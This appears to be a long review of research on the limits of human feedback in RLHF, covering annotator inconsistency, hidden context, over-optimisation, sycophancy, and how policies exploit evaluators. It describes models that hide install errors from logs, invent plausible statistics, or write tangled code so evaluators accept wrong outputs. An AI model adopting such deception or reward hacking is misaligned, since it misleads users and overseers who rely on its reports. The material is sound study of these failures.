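- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot. It contains some information about what they care about, but might change if they noticed something else.
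- A measurement artifact comes from the task, for instance when an annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though these may still be unsettled.

A critic could reply that the standard human model already allows for noise. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but they object that the same model also treats a random answer, or one that depends on the order of the options, as information about how strong a preference is.

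The researchers propose four tests of consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or check whether an annotator takes a consistent position on several items that involve the same value. They had to run their own tests on data that other people had collected for other purposes, which limits what the results can show.

### Two scores for one response

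PRISM looked for pairs of near-identical prompts for which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs (20%). This figure overstates how inconsistent people were, because the responses were also the same in only 65 of the 136. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different answers, as the researchers had asked them to do.

The stricter test used only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model all matched. The scores in these differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by hand:

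| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person scored 63 and 85 |

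The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases, but the researchers had selected the cases for inconsistency, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, but thought people could reasonably see the reply about West as either balanced or evasive.

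All the non-attitudes concerned factual questions or generic exchanges such as greetings. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or writing tasks was a non-attitude. This is in some tension with the paper's warning that the problem is common for the value judgments that matter most to alignment. The pattern arises partly because the researchers used the type of content to help categorize each case. Also, only four cases were about values.

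Some of the repeated scores may not come from separate occasions either. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model together. If the model produced the same text twice, one person could have scored both copies within seconds. Several of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the participant never moved the slider, if it started in the middle. In either case the scores would still be unreliable, but they wouldn't show that anybody's opinion had changed.

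### One request in two wordings

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (most harmful). The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests. A person's ratings of two equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

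One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a differently worded request about the same kind of sabotage 0. About a quarter of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and people could disagree about whether these two are. One prompt asks how to raise the reactor's reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second sounds a little less like sabotage, and its average rating was 65, compared with 80 for the first.

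In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty to a cat. In 8% of cases, people rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. Most of these ratings are hard to explain by any view about harm, but a misread prompt would explain them.

### The harm labels that flipped

According to the paper's abstract, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

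To identify inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Most annotators' ratios averaged less than 1. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the half with higher ratios. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled each prompt by whether most of the panel rated it above 50.

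The appendix supports smaller effects than the abstract reports. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave a different label from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, so the abstract's figure seems to be the sum of the results from two separate filters. The 13 points in the abstract is the gap between the two halves. Leaving out one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by about half that, or six to seven points.

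Even 11% may be high for an ordinary dataset, because a label is much easier to flip when opinion is already close to evenly divided, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. They meant 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle of the range of harm.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it compares ratings of different prompts. A theme can include both a mild question about privacy and a plan for stalking someone. An annotator who carefully rates these 10 and 90 gets a higher ratio than one who rates every privacy prompt 80. This might partly explain why the "consistent" annotators seemed stricter.

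The difference between the two halves still matters, whatever causes it. If annotators with unstable judgments are also more lenient, their errors are systematic and won't average out. Developers can't easily screen for these annotators, since age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

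### Consistent answers to different questions

Consistency tests can't detect annotators who understand the question differently. When annotators are asked which response is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something they can act on. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values, although they might agree if somebody explained which kind of help to judge. Researchers can check for this by interviewing annotators, or by testing whether groups that otherwise answer alike diverge on particular questions.

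Consistent mistakes go undetected too. An annotator who always takes "cheap" to mean the lowest fare could pass all four tests.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to abandon RLHF. They concede that in many of its tasks, some answers are clearly better than others, and annotators probably do have stable preferences between them. Someone comparing two answers about who the South African president is doesn't need settled political views to prefer the one with the right name. The doubts are more serious when developers ask annotators about things like political neutrality, emotional support or harm.

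### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Perhaps experts would do better on such questions. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 responses from four language models. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently rated every response from one to five on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

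The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from rater disagreement or error. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The figures ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for "boundaries", or how clearly a response stated an AI's limits. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

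The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad response could do the most damage. The average deviation was about 0.60 of a point on those topics and 0.46 on ADHD, where they disagreed least.

The interviews explain the result for boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a high score only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

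Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. The evidence for this is good on boundaries but weaker elsewhere. The researchers say C found the responses both inadequate and dangerous, citing C's scores of over 4.7 on the harm factors. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor in the rubric, which would mean C thought the responses nearly harmless.

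This version of the intraclass correlation also counts a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement, even when they all rank the responses in the same order. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, in which this difference cancels out, so the psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had picked the better of two responses. They might not have agreed more on boundaries, since C hardly distinguished between responses.

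In this study, expertise didn't remove disagreement among the three people, but that doesn't show that it never does. We also can't tell whether their judgments were stable, because each of them rated each response only once. Still, A and C could both explain what they were looking for, which someone who scored a greeting at 10 and then 100 probably couldn't do. Their ratings seem to record real preferences about how an AI should behave, and averaging a 4 and a 2 would give a score that neither of them thinks is right.

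Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a defensible position. "There's no blood test for a good response," Expert B told them. But someone could make the ratings agree by adding a rule to the rubric that a good response must say it comes from an AI. Expert A could apply that rule while still thinking it unnecessary, so the disagreement would remain. Whether anyone is entitled to add the rule depends on why the psychiatrists are rating the responses.

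### What an annotator is there to do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers give annotators. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider (extension). They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers (evidence). Or they can have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave (authority). Developers usually don't say which role they have in mind.

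An "error" is something different in each role:

| Role | What counts as an error | What to do with one person who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | An answer the designers would not have given | Overrule them |
| Giving evidence about a fact | A false answer | Consider what they know that others don't |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A misreported view, or an unrepresentative sample | Keep their answer as part of the range of views |
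| Exercising authority | An unfair procedure, or an answer outside any reasonable reading of the question | Count their vote |

If the psychiatrists were extending the judgment of a company that requires the reminder, A's lenient ratings would be errors that a memo could correct. If they were giving evidence about whether the reminder keeps patients safe, either of them could be wrong, and a memo from the company would only hide the error. They have no authority to decide for the public, because nobody chose them to represent it. Coyne argues that a group of annotators can have such authority only if it is random or representative, and probably only if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions.

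Random answers are useless in any of the roles, but non-attitudes matter more in some roles than in others. An annotator who is extending a designer's judgment or checking a fact doesn't need a preference of their own, only the ability to predict the designer's judgment or find the truth. Annotators do need preferences when their answers are supposed to show what the public wants or to decide something on its behalf.

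Coyne finds that annotators play different roles in the work of leading companies. In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators for agreement with their own judgments, so the annotators served as an extension of the researchers. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads the annotators' role here as providing evidence, since the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

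Neither company kept its annotators strictly to one role. The Anthropic researchers discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, which could pull the annotators' independent judgments towards the researchers' own. OpenAI asked annotators how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, and Coyne considers this inconsistent with extension. That criticism seems too strong, because Coyne accepts elsewhere that designers may want annotators to track a fact or a community's standards, and OpenAI may simply have wanted people who would notice offensive language.

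Some combinations can't work, however. If a company picks annotators to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with its staff, the annotators lose the independence that gave them authority. If the company still says the public decided, it also appears to shift responsibility for the results while keeping control of them. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors heard the evidence and because they were chosen at random.

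Most instructions are too vague to give annotators a definite role. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

Suppose a developer shows three annotators the two flights to Lisbon and asks which booking is "better". One remembers that the company's examples favoured low fares and picks the flight through Frankfurt. Another thinks most travellers would hate a night in an airport and picks the direct flight. The third also picks the direct flight, but only because he dislikes Frankfurt. The developer records two votes to one for the direct flight, although each annotator answered a different question.

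## How do annotators' errors become errors in the learned objective?

The two-to-one vote for the direct flight goes into the training data as two wins and one loss, with no record of whether any of the three annotators made a mistake. The harm from such mistakes depends less on their number than on whether they tend to be in the same direction.

### Careless annotators and annotators who can't check

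Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about tenancy law. For each question, annotators compare a correct answer with one that is wrong but sounds more confident. They work fast and sometimes misread, so they pick the correct answer 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume the reward model learns the same score difference for every pair.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if annotators prefer the correct answer 70% of the time, its reward is higher than the wrong answer's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training the policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the correct answer rather than the wrong one by e^(0.85/β), where β sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.5, the odds become about 5.4 to 1, so the policy gives the correct answer about 84% of the time. It does better than its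 annotators because their errors shrank the reward difference but left it positive.

Suppose the annotators are more careful but can check the law in only 40% of cases, and choose correctly in 90% of those. When they can't check, they choose the confident answer. They therefore choose the correct answer in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of comparisons. The difference in score is ln(0.36/0.64), or about −0.58, and the policy gives the correct answer about 24% of the time, down from 50% before training.

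More data makes this worse, if anything, because it makes the wrong ranking more certain. The correct answer has about a 7% chance of winning a majority by luck with 25 comparisons, and practically no chance with 400. More careful annotation doesn't help much either. Annotators who made no mistakes in the cases they could check would still pick the correct answer only 40% of the time.

The annotators' ignorance does damage because they all fall back on the same habit when they can't check an answer. If they tossed a coin instead, the correct answer would win 36% + 30% = 66% of comparisons, nearly as many as with the careless annotators.

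Some evidence suggests that reward models can tolerate random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and added noise to its choices, which reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Smaller reward models trained on these labels kept improving with more data, in much the same pattern as those trained on clean labels. But the noise didn't favour any kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't cover annotators who trust answers because they sound confident.

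### Judging work from a log

An annotator who can't check an answer sees only part of what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation with an assistant that does a task and an evaluator who sees only a partial record of it, such as a log. The evaluator assigns a probability to each possible history of what happened and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected value given those probabilities.

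Standard RLHF ignores the difference between the log and the history, so it learns how good the work looks:

G_obs(s) = E[ G(s′) | o ]

Here s is the real history, o is the log it produces, and G is the true value of a history. The average is taken over every history s′ that the evaluator thinks could have produced the log, with each weighted by the probability the evaluator assigns to it.

Training on G_obs can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the evaluator overestimates its work by more than it would the best policy's. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy's work by less than it would the best policy's, but the work is worse because the policy gave something up to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over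 last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if each history always produces the same log, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look the best.

Their main example is an assistant that installs drivers for an Nvidia chip and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. Suppose a hidden failure is worth one point less than a visible one, and the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after installing them or to have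 hidden a failed CUDA installation.

Counting the drivers, a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and a hidden one is worth −5. The evaluator can't distinguish a hidden failure from stopping early, which is worth 1, and so values the log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by two points but leaves the user one point worse off.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
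|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. It would not do so if the evaluator thought there was more than a five in six chance that a log mentioning only the drivers concealed a failure.

An evaluator's suspicion can cause the other failure, though. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The assistant should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values this at −4.4 because the honest log it produces is short. Trying CUDA and showing the errors is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects it even though the installation usually fails.

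Lang and colleagues trained policies in a simulation of the CUDA task, and the switch from hiding errors to showing them came exactly where the theory predicted. The simulation had only a few states and a mathematically defined evaluator, so it tests the reasoning more than how often this happens with people and language models.

### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

A developer who knows what the annotators could see can sometimes correct for their errors. In the tenancy example, if the developer knew that annotators could check 40% of cases and always chose the confident answer in the rest, they could divide the correct answer's 36% by 40% to recover the 90%. They could not do this if the annotators had been unable to check any cases.

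Lang and colleagues derive a general condition for recovering the true values. Even if the developer knows exactly what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, two sets of values are indistinguishable if they give every log the same expected value, because the evaluator would make the same choices under both. The feedback therefore identifies the true values, up to an added constant, only if no other set built by adding up rewards for individual states gives every log the same expected value as the true set.

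Sometimes annotators' errors don't become errors in the learned objective. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work that leaves no message in the log when it installs successfully. If the log mentions only Python, the assistant could have installed NumPy successfully or never tried. But the value of a history is the sum of the rewards at each step, and the evaluator's choices between other logs reveal enough about those rewards to value the two cases separately.

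The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The developer can therefore infer from the feedback only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function could greatly overvalue success with errors suppressed, undervalue ordinary success enough to keep the average the same, and still fit every choice the evaluator makes. A policy trained on it would suppress errors even though the developer had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

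Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, using two variants of each of two examples. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases. The modified version found it in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback there was also ambiguous. In the fourth case, the modified version still produced a policy that hid errors.

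They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned values. But the developer still has to find out what each evaluator believes. Someone skimming a thousand-line log probably has only a rough impression of how the job went, rather than a probability for every possible history.

### One score for people who differ

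Reward models also lack information about the annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's income, how they interpreted the instructions, and whether they could check the law.

In one published example, a company offers a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are too well off to qualify and lose 1 point by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 points by learning how they could afford college. The average gain from including the information is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it,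 so the reward model scores that answer about 1.39 higher, and the trained chatbot mentions the grant less often.

Each user correctly reported which answer was better for them. The error arose when training combined these reports without recording how much was at stake for each user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs of options equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each option's average share of the votes against the others. This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators care mainly about sleep and 40% mainly about price, so a £95 direct flight to Lisbon beats a £60 trip through Frankfurt by 60 to 40. The developer then adds a £58 trip with a second change at three in the morning. Everyone prefers the Frankfurt trip to this one, but the annotators who care about price still prefer it to the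 direct flight. The Frankfurt trip now averages 70% of the votes and the direct flight 60%, so the Frankfurt trip ranks first even though most annotators prefer the direct flight.

| Option | Votes against the direct flight | Votes against the Frankfurt trip | Votes against the £58 trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, £95 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frankfurt, £60 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
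| Two changes, £58 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks the night in Frankfurt above the direct flight because the developer added an option that nobody ranks first. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants the direct flight to win could help it by claiming to prefer the £58 trip to the night in Frankfurt.

Combining people this way is harmless if the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores then usually rank options by their average value to people. Tiredness might work roughly like this, but income doesn't, since it matters much more for an answer about grants than for one about essay deadlines. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a gain of 20 points and a gain of 1 point each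 count as one vote.

It isn't obvious, however, that developers should always want the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If any mention of government aid would enrage a few users, averaging utilities might give those users a lot of weight, while Borda count would give them much less. Choosing either rule means deciding whose interests prevail, and developers who simply fit a reward model make that decision without considering it.

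Annotators' instructions can be hidden context too. In a dataset that Anthropic released, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

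They then trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each response. The range was wider where the two sets of instructions conflicted, so developers can use it to spot disagreements that a single score would hide, but not to tell which side has more at stake.

### How optimisation enlarges an error

The size of an error in the reward model matters less than what the policy does with it. In the tenancy example, the starting odds were even, and the share of correct answers after training depends heavily on β:

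| β | Careless annotators (correct answer wins 70%) | Annotators who often can't check (correct answer wins 36%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 24% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split exactly. When β is below 1, it exaggerates the split, whether or not the majority is right. Gans (2026) uses a similar model in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and finds that RLHF can amplify a misspecified reward. When objectives may change, Gans favours applying preferences after training, for example by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This makes the objective easier to change later, but selecting by score has its own problem.

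Random errors cancel when a reward model's scores are averaged, but not when the highest-scoring response is selected. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 above the average, but half of that will be error, because a response is more likely to score highest if the model overrates it. In this example, searching through more responses still finds better ones, but quality rises more slowly than the scores. Quality begins to fall if the very highest scores go mostly to poor responses, such as strange ones unlike anything the annotators compared.

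Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then declined. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data.

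Aouad and colleagues propose one. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows and M the number of comparisons. The largest possible gain in true reward then grows roughly like

√( min( log M, K ) )

The smaller of log M and K limits the possible gain. If K is below log M, the developer is wasting data, and if K is well above it, the policy has room to exploit the proxy's errors. Adding data is a weak remedy because the limit depends on the logarithm of M. When log M is the smaller of the two, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

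The researchers tested the effect of M with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fit the results closely. They selected or reweighted responses that a model had already written, and left policy training and human judgments for future work. The formula also assumes that the only errors in the labels are random. If annotators trust confident responses, more comparisons would allow the policy to move further in the wrong direction.

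A reward model that does well on a test set can still be a bad one to optimise. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the reference. Training raised one smaller judge's agreement with the reference from 60% to 83% on a fixed set of comparisons. This judge reasoned before giving a verdict. When a policy learned from the trained judge, its rating by the reference rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542, though its peak had been lower.

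The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed comparisons than the judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a smaller check with a different reference was inconclusive. Still, we would expect this result when a policy drifts away from the comparisons used to test its judge, which in this case only compared stories written by people.

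Collecting fresh judgments as the policy changes should therefore help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. Methods that leave out the reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization, also over-optimise.

In theory, the decline could end very badly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that even a policy with no information about the world or the goal could meet. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world beyond recognition.

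Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent almost always causes a catastrophic outcome unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about the true reward, and each comparison provides at most one bit. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes the outcome valuable as well as safe. This result resembles the peak of the curve Gao and colleagues measured.

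The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the agent maximises the proxy without restraint. The penalty in RLHF exists to prevent that, and if Turner is right about what training produces, the policy might not maximise anything. The theorem is a good reason to keep the penalty, but it doesn't show that trained systems will behave like the maximisers it describes.

### How training increases agreement with false beliefs

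Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from annotators' choices through the reward model to the policy.

Suppose a tenant writes that they must give six months' notice, which is wrong. The starting model agrees in a share p₁ of its responses and corrects the tenant in the remaining share p₀. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses, where r is the score, and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. After training:

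share that agree = p₁m₁ / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, p₁ is close to zero and there is usually little agreement to amplify.

Weak optimisation favours the kind of response with the higher average score, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose every correcting response scores 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, but the tenth is unusually warm and scores 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, so the reward model seems to favour correction. If the starting model agrees half the time, weak optimisation (β = 10) lowers this slightly, to 49.6%. Stronger optimisation raises it, to 64% with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.5. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised version would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

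The average scores come from annotators' choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it are above zero. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so correction gets the higher average score. A mild, widespread preference for agreement can therefore be harmless if annotators almost always reject agreement in the worst cases.

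Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

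Annotators might favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since anyone who holds a false belief will probably favour an answer that confirms it.

They also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract β · ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing response when m₁ > m₀. In the example with β = 1, this is about 0.57 points and brings agreement back to 50%. But the developer must apply the penalty only when the user is wrong, since tenants who have their notice period right should be told so. Recognizing which tenants are right takes the same knowledge of the law that the annotators often lacked.

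## What happens when approval and real benefit are measured separately?

Suppose training raises the share of a model's tenancy advice that evaluators approve from 60% to 70%. The advice may have become more accurate or only more convincing, and an experimenter can't tell which from approval rates alone. The experimenter needs a second measure that the evaluators don't influence, such as an answer key written by people who had time to check the law. With both measures, the experimenter can also calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. If that rate rises with training, the model's mistakes have become harder to spot.

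It also matters whose approval the developer measures. Annotators don't need the advice they rate, while users have to live with its consequences but may also enjoy being told they were right. A finding about one group may not hold for the other.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used both measures on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Paid evaluators then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. The average passage would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The independent standard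 was a benchmark's full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on evaluators' judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put their own questions to two models and say which did better. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' ratings (0.59) almost as well as those ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

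| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three rows. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They seem to have made an effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

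Wen and colleagues looked at what had fooled the evaluators. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one answer where the original model had sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators could hardly follow, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the evaluator could easily find its fault.

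### A reward model without the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on much of this. The three researchers set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could only score how good the argument sounded.

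The policy also had little information, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it rated about 86 to 88% of the cut ones as no longer containing enough to answer the question. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

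They repaired one setting, the reading task with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the passages, switched to a newer language model that could take in long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned reward also rose. They found no reward hacking, which they define as the learned reward going up while true accuracy goes down.

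This is good evidence that the original setup was unusually bad, but it doesn't show that the missing passages caused all the problems. When Chandna and colleagues removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell in the original. Their summary nevertheless attributes the effect entirely to the missing information.

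They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody asked people to judge the arguments from the repaired runs. Wen and colleagues' main claim holds if approval rises while accuracy stays the same. The model that reached 72% accuracy might also have become more persuasive about the 28% it got wrong.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. This reply has some merit, because annotators who can't check an answer do judge it by how it sounds, as the theory of limited evaluators predicts. But an annotator with three minutes can look something up, and this reward model never could. A developer also wouldn't normally hide the passage from the model that has to answer questions about it, and the original paper didn't explain that the passage had been hidden.

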